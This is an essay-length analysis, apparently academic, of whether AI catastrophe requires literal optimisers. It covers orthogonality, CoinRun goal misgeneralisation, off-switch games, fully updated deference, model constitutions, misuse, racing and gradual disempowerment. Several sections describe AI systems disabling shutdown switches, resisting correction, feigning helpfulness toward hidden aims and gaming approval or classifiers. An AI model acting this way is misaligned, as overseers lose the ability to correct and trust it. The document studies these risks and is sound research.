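The general principle behind this case is the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) claims that intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", so almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at working out means to ends, which Müller and Cannon call instrumental intelligence.

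Bostrom compared the thesis with David Hume's view that beliefs alone never move anyone to act, because action also requires a desire. If Hume was right, no amount of knowledge about human wishes could motivate a machine that had no desire to fulfil them. Bostrom argued that the thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs can motivate by themselves, because a strong enough standing desire might override those beliefs, or a very intelligent machine might never form them. He also borrowed Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. This man may be irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner, and the thesis is only about that kind of ability.

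Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, wrote that the orthogonality thesis "taken literally, is false". In *General Purpose Intelligence*, he pointed out that an agent whose goal was to become much less intelligent would not stay intelligent for long, and that an agent could not function if describing its goal took five planets' worth of material. He therefore defended a narrower claim, that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, provided the goal is not too complex and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence.

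In his most persuasive argument, he points out that anyone who denies this must believe there is some goal G that no efficient agent could pursue. Suppose a powerful being truthfully threatens to destroy a human society unless it designs such an agent, and gives the society a million years and enormous resources. The denier must believe that the society would fail, and that it couldn't pursue G effectively itself, however badly it wanted to. That is hard to believe of a goal like making paperclips, which people already pursue competently when they are paid to.

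Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* argues for a stronger claim, that an agent with a strange goal need not be twisted or inefficient. If aliens offered a fortune for paperclips, working out how to earn it would take all the planning that a paperclip maximiser needs. Wanting the paperclips for their own sake would not make that planning harder.

If critics mean step 3 as a law about all intelligent systems, these arguments refute it, because a law fails if even one exception is possible. They do not show that exceptions are common. The thesis allows for a morally good superintelligence as readily as one that only makes paperclips, and it does not establish how likely either is.

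Bostrom wrote in a footnote that the thesis does not imply that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence any particular goal. Armstrong thought the thesis was useful to designers mainly as a warning that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals. He noted that real teams will use specific methods and aim at a narrow range of goals.

Writers on the subject have not always kept to this limit. *a tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* accuses them of defending the modest claim about possibility and then relying on a much bolder one, that we should expect almost no relationship between intelligence and motivation and therefore expect alignment to fail. The accusation is fair whenever someone cites orthogonality as evidence that a future machine will probably be hostile. Bostrom's own paper also says that a machine with a simple goal, such as counting sand, would be easier to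 build than one with humanlike values. That may be true, but it is a claim about engineering and does not follow from the thesis. Claims about likelihood need evidence about how machines actually come to have goals.

### Goals that nobody wrote

In the older version of the argument, programmers write a formula and the machine follows it literally. Developers do not build today's leading systems that way, and Yudkowsky no longer relies on that version. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, his colleague at MIRI, argue that the danger comes from training.

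According to AI Frontiers' summary of the book, a model begins with billions of random numbers, called weights, and produces useless output. A program then adjusts each weight slightly, depending on whether it made the correct output more or less likely, and repeats this billions of times. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the result to a plant that someone has watered and left in the sun. Developers get a capable system without knowing what it wants, just as the grower gets a plant without knowing how photosynthesis works. The book's online resource page lists the fourth chapter as "You Don't Get What You Train For".

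Their main analogy is with evolution. Natural selection favoured genes that left more copies of themselves. It produced people who like sweet food and sex, because in the ancestral environment those tastes tended to lead to surviving children. People later invented sucralose and contraception, which satisfy the tastes without providing nourishment or children. Biologists understand what selection favoured, but this doesn't make them want as many children as possible. This is probably the best real example of an intelligent creature understanding what the process that shaped it was selecting for without caring about it.

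Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point in *Orthogonality*, a supplement on the book's website. They imagine birds that evolved to feel that a nest is correct only if it holds a prime number of stones. One bird explains that "thirteen is correct" is a true answer to a question that birds are born to ask, and that aliens who pursue other things are not disagreeing about the answer. An alien could learn to predict the birds' verdict on any nest and still have no desire to make a nest correct.

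Researchers had already produced a simple version of this divergence in a video game. They call it goal misgeneralisation, where a trained system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its trainers did not intend. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin. The agent received a reward only for getting the coin, which was at the far right-hand end of every training level.

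"Get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" therefore required the same actions throughout training. To find out which goal the agent had learned, the researchers placed the coin at random positions in new levels. The agent still dodged the monsters and cleared the obstacles, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin in even a small share of the training levels, the agent made this mistake much less often.

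This small game-playing program had no grasp of language and no knowledge of what its trainers wanted, so it cannot show that a system may know what its trainers want and not care. It does show that training can instil a goal nobody chose, even when the reward is exactly right, and that a little variety in the training can do much to prevent this.

An agent that optimised its reward literally would have gone for the coin, as the researchers wanted. The CoinRun agent did not, so it followed neither the literal reward nor the researchers' intention. The evolutionary case is similar, since a person who literally pursued genetic fitness would not use contraception.

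The newer version of the argument therefore fits badly with the premise that catastrophe requires a literal optimiser. In training, the formal objective is the score used to adjust the weights, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect the finished system to pursue something else. Such a system would have no written goal to interpret too literally, so if it caused a catastrophe, the premise would be false.

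One could defend the premise by calling a system literal whenever its makers' intentions do not motivate it. The systems Yudkowsky and Soares fear are literal in that broad sense, but they have not misinterpreted anything. Hibbard and Loosemore's original complaint, that it is absurd for a brilliant machine to misinterpret its goal so badly, therefore does not apply to them.

A system with a strange goal could cause a catastrophe without being hostile. Soares explained on the podcast *Clearer Thinking* that if powerful systems don't care about people at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, people tend to die as a side effect. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the book's website, imagines a system with every human desire except the desire for novelty. It would steer towards a future in which the same "best" day repeats for ever. Yudkowsky and Soares don't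 think this outcome is plausible, because engineers skilled enough to get everything else right could almost certainly stop the system in time. They use it to argue that even a system with many human desires could cause a disaster if it lacked one important desire.

### When one training process shapes both

The main objection to the newer version is that it separates knowledge from goals, a division that made sense only for the older machines. Bostrom's programmers wrote the goal, and the machine later learned about the world, so the two could easily differ. In a language model, the same adjustments to the same weights produce both knowledge and tendencies to act. A model trained on enormous amounts of human writing already has a concept of kindness when developers start training it to behave kindly. The easiest way for training to produce kind behaviour may be to connect that concept to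 the model's choices. Evolution could not do the same with genetic fitness, because our ancestors had no concept of it.

*Constitutional AI Alignment* (2026) applies this point to Yudkowsky's burning building example. It accepts that a safe system must understand at least an entire human morality, but replies that a language model trained on tens of trillions of tokens (fragments of words) already does. If so, developers don't have to write down the man's countless preferences about his mother and need only get the system to act on what it already knows. Another essay, *selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, likens training to selective breeding rather than natural selection. Breeders have a trait in mind, look at the animals they get, and choose again if they don't like them. Natural selection had no breeder to notice that humans were inventing contraceptives.

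This objection is much stronger than Loosemore's charge of incoherence, because it allows for the possibility of a system understanding a goal without caring about it, but gives a reason to expect that trained systems won't be like that.

The best argument for this view is that training selects for what a system does, and different motives can produce the same behaviour in training. A model that understands its trainers very well may behave helpfully because it wants what they want, because it wants their approval, or because it has some unrelated aim and has worked out that pleasing them is the safest policy for now. Only a system that understands its trainers can act on the third motive. Better understanding therefore makes it easier for a system to learn the right goal, but also for a wrong goal to go unnoticed.

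Training can even favour a wrong goal. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 training tasks, human raters score a model's answers. On 9,900 tasks, they reward the answer they would want if they knew all the facts. On the other 100, they reward an answer that looks right but isn't. A model that always gives the answer they would want if fully informed scores 9,900, while a model that aims at their approval scores 10,000, provided it knows where they make mistakes. The two models may understand the raters equally well, but the one that cares less about what they meant scores higher. Training a model's understanding and motives together therefore doesn't guarantee that it will care about what it understands.

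That is a good answer to the claim that a single training process guarantees that the two will match, but it is far from showing that they will usually diverge. A hundred extra points may be too little pressure to displace a goal that the model learned early and that works almost everywhere. A model that simply wants to help may also be easier for training to find than one that has to work out, for each task, how a helpful model would behave. Yudkowsky and Soares are confident that training will go wrong, but neither the analogy with evolution nor the possibility of hidden motives justifies that much confidence.

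Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, their essay on Yudkowsky and Soares, that such claims cannot be tested at all. The objection has some force against the claim that a motive could produce perfect behaviour in every test until the system is too powerful to stop. But weaker forms of the claim can be tested, as the CoinRun researchers did by moving the coin. The equivalent for a language model is to find situations where doing what people meant requires a different action from pursuing some other goal that fits the training, and to see which action the model chooses.

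## The case for objectives that refer to what people meant

The critics expect intelligence to stop a machine from taking its goals literally, while Yudkowsky and his allies do not. A third group of researchers thinks literalness depends on the machine's design, and that engineers can remove this fault by making the objective refer to what people meant.

In the model of choice described above, what a machine learns changes only its probabilities, not its utilities. If its objective refers to what its makers meant, the machine is also uncertain about which utilities are correct. When it learns that its makers would hate a plan, it values the plan itself less, even if they could never find out about it.

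### Goals as hypotheses

The idea predates the dispute over smileys. Yudkowsky (2001) presented an early version in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, proposing that a machine should treat its highest goals as hypotheses about "Friendliness", his word for behaving well towards people, rather than as its definition. What the programmers say is then evidence about Friendliness, much as a thermometer reading is evidence about the temperature.

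He explained the advantage using the example of a machine that has three goals and is certain of all of them. Its programmers want to delete the third. If the machine lets them, its future self will pursue only two of its present goals instead of all three, so by those goals it is better to stop them. A machine that regards the three goals as its best guess about something outside itself can accept the deletion as a correction.

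Yudkowsky also calculated how much a correction could change the machine's confidence in an action. In 100,000 imagined cases, the action is Friendly in 90,000. The programmers approve in 72,000 of these, wrongly object in 9, and otherwise say nothing. In the 10,000 cases where the action is unFriendly, they object in 9,000, wrongly approve in 100 and say nothing in 900. An objection is therefore right 9,000 times out of 9,009, and it cuts the machine's confidence that the action is Friendly from 90 per cent to 0.1 per cent. Silence raises that confidence to about 95 per cent, because these programmers are more often silent about Friendly actions than unFriendly ones.

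The same text contains imaginary conversations in which this goes wrong. A programmer tells a machine to love its mommy and daddy, and it decides to turn the universe into copies of him. He tries to fix this by making the real aim his satisfaction with its goals, so it plans to rewire his brain. In the last conversation, the machine reasons that a ten-second delay does very little harm if its plan is right and prevents a calamity if the plan is wrong, so it asks him first.

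Yudkowsky warned that a system whose objective refers to what people meant would end up pursuing whatever signals could adjust its goals, unless its designers defined it very carefully. It would then aim for the programmers' typed approval, which would give it a reason to take over the keyboard.

### A reward as evidence

Sixteen years later, a Berkeley group that included Russell turned a similar idea into an algorithm. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) begins with Alice, an engineer whose robot has to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass where possible. She writes a reward function, which gives each route a score, with only lawns and dirt paths in mind. Because she never thought about lava, her function gives it an arbitrary score, and a robot that maximises the function may drive straight into any lava it meets.

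The remedy is for the robot to assume that Alice chose her function because it leads to good behaviour in the places she was thinking of. If w is the function she wrote, w* is what she really wants, and M is the environment she had in mind, then

P(w | w*, M) ∝ exp(β × V)

Here V is the average value, as measured by w*, of the routes the robot takes in M when it follows w, and β is how good a designer the robot assumes Alice is. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each candidate for w*, given what she wrote. There was no lava in M, so candidates that differ only in how they score lava fit her function equally well. The robot therefore learns that Alice has told it nothing about lava, but not that lava is bad.

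The robot also needs a rule for acting on that uncertainty, and maximising the average reward is not enough. Suppose the target is worth 10, the short route crosses one square of lava, and a detour subtracts 1. The robot assigns equal probability to the lava square being worth −10, 0 or +10. The short route is then worth 0, 10 or 20, which averages 10, while the detour is worth 9. A robot that maximises the average drives through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had their robot choose the route with the best worst case, which here is the detour.

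They tested this on grid maps. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and 5 per cent of each test map was lava. They compared the inferring robot with a "literal optimiser", a robot that planned directly with the written function. The inferring robot reliably avoided lava in the simple versions, where sensors reported the type of terrain, and it still avoided lava when it had only raw sensor readings and no lava indicator. Both robots did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. The literal optimiser did worse because the classifier sometimes mistook lava for the target. The inferring robot had a harder inference to make, because the behaviour it reasoned from had been planned on terrain the classifier had already sorted. It had to find a reward function that matched this behaviour and also work out how uncertain that function was.

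The inferring robot and the literal one differed only in how they treated the function Alice had written. The inferring robot had no more information about lava and was no better at planning. This is good evidence, though on a small scale, that literalness comes from a system's design and that avoiding it doesn't require great intelligence.

A robot using this method avoids anything its designer forgot to consider, even something good like a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thought the robot should ask her about such things. The method also requires a set of candidate objectives that includes something close to what she wants, and a roughly correct idea of the mistakes designers make.

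### The off-switch game

Alice's function is a single piece of evidence, whereas an assistance game, also known as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, treats everything a person does as evidence. The human and the machine share the same payoff, the human's utility. The human acts on that utility, while the machine starts with a range of guesses about it and learns by watching her.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, used this set-up to ask when a robot would let someone switch it off. The robot is considering an action that may be good or bad for a person. It can act at once and bypass her, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait while she decides whether to press the switch. Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4, that switching off is worth 0, and that she always decides correctly:

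- Act at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- Switch off: 0
- Defer to her: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot defers because it learns from the human's decision. If she allows the action, it must be good for her, and if she presses the off switch, the robot has avoided doing harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring to a perfectly rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. This holds even if the robot is very confident, though a robot already certain of her utility would gain nothing by waiting.

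Real people make mistakes. If she chooses wrongly 30 per cent of the time, deferring is worth 0.6 × 0.7 × 10 + 0.4 × 0.3 × (−20) = 1.8, which is much less than 6 but still the best option. Now suppose the robot thinks the action is good with probability 0.9. Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7, and deferring to the same person is worth 0.9 × 0.7 × 10 + 0.1 × 0.3 × (−20) = 5.7. The robot stops deferring because it expects to lose 2.7 through her vetoes of good actions and gain only 1.4 from her vetoes of bad ones. It would defer again if her error rate fell below about 18 per cent.

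Sometimes a designer would want the robot to ignore a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, and they think it would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off switch. They also assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, which is a more favourable view of human judgement than a fixed 30 per cent error rate. But in the second example the robot ignores the person because of its own estimates, 0.9 for the action and a 30 per cent error rate for her. If either number is wrong, it may override her when she is right. Designers can't solve this by making the robot extremely uncertain about everything, because it would then be of little use.

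Deference can also fail when the human and the robot have different information. In the original game, the human knows what the action is worth to her. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) lets each player see only part of the situation, and proves that a robot may then disable its switch even when the human is perfectly rational. The robot always defers to a human who has more information than it has, and never to one who has less. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to control a machine that knows far more than its makers.

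*Human Control* (2023) lists conditions under which a machine of this kind obeys a shutdown command. The machine must know what the human values and what she can see, and it must have control over whether it shuts down. The human must not ask for a shutdown that isn't needed. Outside such conditions, the machine can often fail to obey.

### When the machine has learned all it can

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn what the person wants only by letting her decide. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues pointed out that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needed from those sources, and then make the decision itself.

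In the example above, the robot could have a strong incentive to do this. With a 60 per cent chance that the action is good and a human who errs 30 per cent of the time, deferring is worth 1.8. Suppose the robot could instead disable its switch, study her until it knew for certain whether the action was good for her, and act only if it was. That plan is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, and she is better off too if the robot's method of studying people is sound. But the 6 is the robot's own estimate. If its method is faulty, an action that it rates at +10 may be worth −20 to her, and she can no longer stop it.

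Researchers at MIRI call this the problem of fully updated deference. They were trying to design a corrigible machine, which lets people correct it or shut it down. Uncertainty gives a machine a reason to consult people only while they can give it useful information. That reason disappears once the machine has updated on all the evidence it expects to get. A machine that can foresee this has a reason to resist being shut down now.

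*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the problem by describing a machine whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. People try to shut it down, arguing that only they know which colour that is. The machine asks them, they say red, and it kills everyone and makes red paperclips. Its goal depended on human preferences, but in the wrong way, and it no longer needed people once they had answered.

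The essay prompted a short exchange between Russell and Yudkowsky. Russell objected that the paperclip machine must have started by assigning zero probability to everything people actually want. He argued that a machine with weak initial assumptions would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. Even if it ended up slightly wrong, people who got 99.9 per cent of the achievable value would, in his view, probably still do far better than they could on their own.

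Yudkowsky answered that a machine stops investigating when it no longer expects further evidence to be worth gathering, which can happen long before it is certain. He thought that any rule people can currently state for learning human values would settle on values far from the true ones, and that maximising those would destroy everything people care about. He agreed with Russell that a good learning rule would be much simpler than a full description of human values, so looking for one is progress. But he thought the machine would resist anyone who tried to correct a mistake in the rule.

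A machine's uncertainty about what people want protects them from many mistakes in an instruction, but Yudkowsky is right that it doesn't protect them from a mistake in the rule the machine uses to interpret people. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, had already shown this with examples in which a programmer's error in the reward model removes the machine's incentive to obey a shutdown command. Those examples don't settle whether such errors would be fatal. Yudkowsky asserted in the exchange that every rule we can state would end up far from human values, but he didn't derive this. Russell's figure of 99.9 per cent depends on the assumption that a small error does people little harm, which Yudkowsky disputes.

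A machine with a faulty learning rule follows that rule literally, regardless of what its designers were trying to capture, even though it no longer takes its instructions literally. If it caused a catastrophe, it would still be a literal optimiser, so the literalness premise would still hold. Yudkowsky warned of the same fault in 2001, when he described goals turning into proxies for the signals that adjust them.

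Some researchers have kept working within assistance games. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models the shutdown problem as a special case of an assistance game, in which the machine also has to learn whether the human wants to shut it down. Others have taken different approaches. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no agent that simply maximises a single reward function can meet five standard criteria for corrigibility in every environment of a broad class. In some of these environments, the agent can permanently replace its reward with a constant more than twice as large as anything it could otherwise earn.

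There has also been practical progress. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes a system called AssistanceZero as the first scalable approach to assistance games. The system helped effectively in a version of Minecraft with more than 10^400 possible goals. But the researchers decided which goals were possible, so the result doesn't address the worry about a machine whose starting assumptions leave out what people want.

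### Goals in ordinary language

Assistance games are hard to combine with the way developers build leading systems. In 2022, *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* found no natural place to insert uncertainty about human values when training a deep learning system. Russell replied that this was a problem only for deep learning, which future systems might combine with parts that people can program directly. Language models then made it simpler to refer to intent, because developers could state the goal in ordinary words and have the model interpret them.

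The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini defended this approach in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023). A language agent, in their sense, is a program built around a language model. It stores its beliefs, goals and plans as sentences, which the model uses to choose the next action. People can therefore read its plans. The designer doesn't have to turn the goal into a reward function, so there is no formula to get wrong. The agent also doesn't have to infer its goal from a pattern of rewards, as the CoinRun agent had to when it learned to run to the end of the level.

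This only partly answers Bostrom's worry that programmers would have to define happiness in terms of memory registers. The agent's behaviour comes from the model that reads the goal in the text file, and training may have given that model tendencies that the file doesn't mention. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini contrasted language agents with agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Developers now routinely use reinforcement learning on the models inside language agents, so the contrast is weaker than it was in 2023.

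Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the Historical Value Misspecification Argument* (2023) argued that language models should make MIRI more optimistic. Barnett wrote that Yudkowsky, Soares, Bensinger and others at MIRI had once thought it very hard to specify a function that separates good outcomes from bad ones as people would. By 2023, anyone could describe an outcome to OpenAI's GPT-4 and get roughly the judgement of an ordinary person. Barnett concluded that an adequate specification had arrived early, in a form that people could consult and inspect. He did not accuse MIRI of predicting that a superintelligence would fail to understand human values, and he said that the specification did not solve the whole problem of making AI safe.

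The three men replied that he had misread them. Yudkowsky distinguished getting human values into a machine's predictions from getting them into its preferences, and said MIRI had always been talking about the second. He accepted that the first helps, because a system has to represent a value before it can pursue it, but he considered it much easier. Soares and Bensinger also denied that GPT-4's answers had overturned their earlier arguments. Bensinger had already said in 2013 that the machine would know what people meant.

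This doesn't fully answer Barnett, because a judgement that developers can consult is more useful than one they can't access inside a finished superintelligence. They can use it to score a system's behaviour in training or to check its plans before it acts. But a system trained on a judge's scores may learn to get high scores without doing what people meant. Barnett showed that one part of the problem was easier than many people had thought, but the part Yudkowsky calls the main one remains.

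People already disagreed before GPT-4 about how much harm a judge's errors could do. In a discussion attached to Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, imagined a machine that carries out people's orders and consults them as it works, then one that consults them only occasionally and otherwise predicts what they would say. Christiano argued that most of the second machine's mistakes would be ordinary ones, like getting a task slightly wrong. A machine doesn't need a subtle grasp of ethics to predict that people won't order their own deaths. He also thought that developers could train a classifier to recognise most instructions that a person would strongly object to.

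Yudkowsky replied that if such a machine could kill its users only by making a wrong prediction, Christiano would have solved the central problem in principle. He doubted that anyone had such a design. He expected the machine's search to find some extreme proposal that people would approve by mistake. The machine would then have predicted their approval correctly, and the proposal would still kill them.

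Christiano allowed that something might go wrong if a system optimised its plans to get past the classifier, though he said such optimisation should never happen. The two positions are therefore closer than they first appear. Predicting what people would say about a sensible plan is fairly safe, because modest errors lead to modest harm. Searching a vast number of plans for the one people would rate highest is much more dangerous, because the search favours plans that people overrate. An objective that refers to intent gives the most protection when the system isn't searching very hard for ways to satisfy it.

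### What developers tell their models

AI companies now write down how they want their models to interpret people. Anthropic trains its Claude models with a document it calls a constitution, and released a new version in January 2026. In *Claude's constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and to attend to the goals behind them. In the announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic says it wants models to apply broad principles "rather than mechanically following specific rules". It therefore explains its reasons to Claude, so that the model can work out what to do in situations nobody foresaw.

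Anthropic makes an exception for what it calls hard constraints, which Claude must never break. One of them, as Fortune (2026) reported, forbids meaningful help with bioweapons attacks. Anthropic made these rules rigid deliberately. It admits that rigid rules can work badly in unexpected situations, but they are more predictable and easier to test. They also don't depend on the model's reading of anyone's intentions, so a clever argument about what Anthropic really meant should not weaken them.

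OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. In a 2026 account of its approach, OpenAI explains that each instruction has a level of authority, and that when instructions conflict, the model should prioritise "the letter and spirit" of the ones with higher authority. The Spec also says that an agent working on a long task should fill in details its instructions leave out, but carefully control the side effects of its actions.

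A document that asks a model to follow people's meaning does not show that the model does so, and neither company claims that it does. Anthropic's *Claude’s constitution* warns that Claude's behaviour may not always match the ideals it describes, and says Anthropic will report the differences openly. When OpenAI tested its models against an earlier version of the Spec, it found significant improvement over its best system of the previous May, but also "significant room for growth". Experiments and incident reports are needed to show what agents do with the intentions they understand.

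The approach also might not remain safe even if models followed it well. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that models must follow the spirit of their rules and people's implicit requests for the system to work, and he says language models are good at this. But he worries about what happens when a much more capable system reasons from the spirit of a rule to conclusions that the rule's writers never considered. He compares this to Isaac Asimov's novels, in which robots required to protect individual people conclude that they must protect humanity as a whole, and begin to steer its history in secret.

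## The case that faithful systems can also bring about catastrophe

Suppose designers succeed in building objectives that refer to what people meant. Each system does what its instructor intended, fills gaps in its instructions sensibly and asks when it is unsure. Such a system is faithful, so it is not a literal optimiser. If faithful systems can still bring about a catastrophe, the literalness premise is false.

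In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish three meanings of "objective": the criterion developers train a system on, the instruction someone gives it in use, and the goal that best describes what it then does. The CoinRun agent's training criterion was reaching the coin, but running to the right-hand end described its behaviour better. A system is faithful if it does what the person instructing it meant, whatever criterion it was trained on.

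*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists five ways advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, defined as the deaths of at least 100 million people or something comparably bad. Only takeover by misaligned systems requires machines with the wrong goals. The others are world domination by people who control obedient machines, a war to stop a rival from building advanced AI, a series of smaller disruptions that ends in collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to systems that each do as they are told. These dangers rest on different assumptions, so rejecting one danger gives little reason to reject the rest.

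One coherent case would refute the premise, but how much anyone should worry about that case depends on its weakest step.

### Obeying someone who means harm

The simplest counterexample is a person who wants to kill as many people as possible and has a powerful system that understands this and helps. Sienicki and Sienicki note that such misuse needs no gap between what the user wants and what the system does. Understanding the user better makes the system more dangerous in this case, since a system that took the instructions too literally might fail to carry out the plan.

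A small group could also use obedient machines to take over a country. Rulers have always needed other people to fight, keep records and pay taxes, and those people can refuse. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) observe in *Gradual Disempowerment* that even the worst regimes in history relied on human participation, which left people some influence over them. A general with a faithful machine army would not need soldiers willing to fire on a crowd.

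*AI-enabled coups* is a forum discussion of a 2025 report by Tom Davidson and co-authors on how a small group could use AI to seize power. One commenter remarks that if machines took over a country on someone's orders and then handed it to that person, alignment would seem to be working. The commenter also thinks such a coup would make it easier for misaligned systems to seize power, because the plotters would have to trust their machines and could not easily use other people to keep the machines in check.

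The argument's weak step is its assumption that someone could get hold of a sufficiently powerful system that will obey. Developers train their models to refuse some orders, as Anthropic does with its hard constraints. This stops an ordinary user if the training holds, but it offers little protection against whoever controls the training.

World domination would also require what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to overpower everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that building the best system first would provide one. A country with AI at, say, level 30 might dominate rivals at level 15 but not rivals at level 29. Rivals could also catch up by stealing the leading model, since companies cannot currently stop a determined state from doing so. Or they could sabotage or bomb the data centres where it runs.

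These obstacles protect states from one another more than they protect citizens whose own government controls the most capable systems in the country. But a coup in one country is not yet a catastrophe on the scale considered here. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that concentrated power leads to permanent disempowerment only if every means of correcting it fails, and nobody has shown that this is likely.

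### Orders with unforeseen results

People can also give a well-meant order without realising what it will do. Suppose a ministry asks a system to eradicate a crop pest. The system understands that the ministry wants to protect the harvest and the farm workers, and it chooses a method that protects both. The pest disappears, but other species depended on it, and their collapse destroys far more food than the pest ate.

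Whether this is a failure of faithfulness depends on what the system knew. If it foresaw the collapse and did not warn the ministry, it was not serving the ministry's purpose of having more food. If it warned the ministry and the ministry went ahead anyway, the ministry acted recklessly. The system was faithful and the ministry blameless only if neither could have foreseen the result.

The main weakness of this route is that a more capable system should foresee more, so a faithful system powerful enough to cause a catastrophe by accident would often be able to warn people about it. This safeguard might fail if thousands of systems acted faster than anyone could read their reports, or if the harm came from a combination of orders that no single system knew about.

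Sienicki and Sienicki prove that a system loses little real value if the criterion it is given closely matches what people want. Let G_S be a plan's score under that criterion, and G_H its score according to what people want. If the two never differ by more than ε for any available plan, then choosing the plan with the highest G_S loses at most 2ε of real value. With ε = 3, for example, the system might choose a plan worth 75 that it scores at 78 over one worth 80 that it scores at 77. The loss is 5 points, within the limit of 6.

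The same reasoning applies if G_S is the value a well-informed system assigns to plans based on its instructor's present wishes, and G_H is how the instructor would judge the results afterwards. But the guarantee holds only if the error is small for every available plan, including those the instructor has never thought about. The ministry may have been almost exactly right about every method of pest control it had used before and badly wrong about eradication. The guarantee also helps little if the scores themselves leave out a disaster.

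### Faithful agents on opposing sides

Systems that each serve their own side well can do great damage together. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), capable, aligned agents can produce arbitrarily bad outcomes even when their objectives are arbitrarily similar.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the reasoning of people who favour racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of thinking. In this reasoning, two countries each choose whether to race. If neither races, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country does better by racing whatever the other does, since 4 beats 3 and 2 beats 0, yet both end up with 2 when they could have had 3. A faithful adviser to either government would recommend racing if it accepted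 these payoffs, without having misunderstood anything.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reduce the payoff from 2 to 1 when both countries race, because they think racing leaves less time for safety work and makes war more likely. Racing is still the better choice for each country, but the shared result is worse. They also mention that the dangers of a race, such as human extinction, might be worse than letting a rival win. The case for racing therefore depends on how bad a race would be. If the payoff when both race were −1, a country that expected its rival to race would do better to hold back and get 0.

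One way the rivalry could kill enormous numbers of people is through nuclear war. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side's ability to strike back after an attack. An AI system that helps a navy track enemy submarines does what the navy wants, but the enemy may then fear losing its weapons in a surprise attack and prepare to launch at the first ambiguous warning. Faster military decisions would leave less time for a phone call that might clear up a mistake. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also worry that swarms of autonomous weapons could do great damage without obviously crossing a nuclear red line, until the victim felt forced to retaliate.

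The weakest assumption in this route is that the rivals will fail to reach an agreement. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that countries can influence whether their opponents race, through cooperation and carefully designed deterrence. Faithful agents could help their governments find and monitor a deal. But Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, replying to critics of their work on how humanity might survive AI, point out that deterrence works only between powers of roughly comparable strength. They were writing about humans facing much stronger machines, but a state that has fallen far behind a rival would have the same problem.

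A war to stop a rival from building AGI is a weaker counterexample to the literalness premise, because it could break out before anyone had built a powerful optimiser, in which case no optimiser would have caused it.

Large numbers of agents could be dangerous even without open conflict. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one participant expects people to lose track of millions of interacting agents while depending on them too heavily to switch them off. Another comment describes such interactions more as something that worsens other risks than as a risk of their own.

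### Handing over control one decision at a time

People could also lose control of their future without a war, a coup or even a bad decision. Kulveit and colleagues call this gradual disempowerment. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but mainly because these systems need human labour and thought.

Their main example is the economy. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of US output, and for over a century about 60 per cent of output has gone to labour. A shop sells coffee because customers have money, and most of them have money because somebody needs their work. If machines do the work more cheaply, wages disappear and businesses have less reason to make what people want.

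Each step towards this can be voluntary. A firm whose managers approve every purchase might take a day to respond to a change in prices, while a rival that lets its system buy without approval takes a minute. The managers may prefer to keep checking, but they will lose business if they do. Young people have less reason to train for work that machines will soon do, and the resulting shortage of skilled people makes the machines more necessary.

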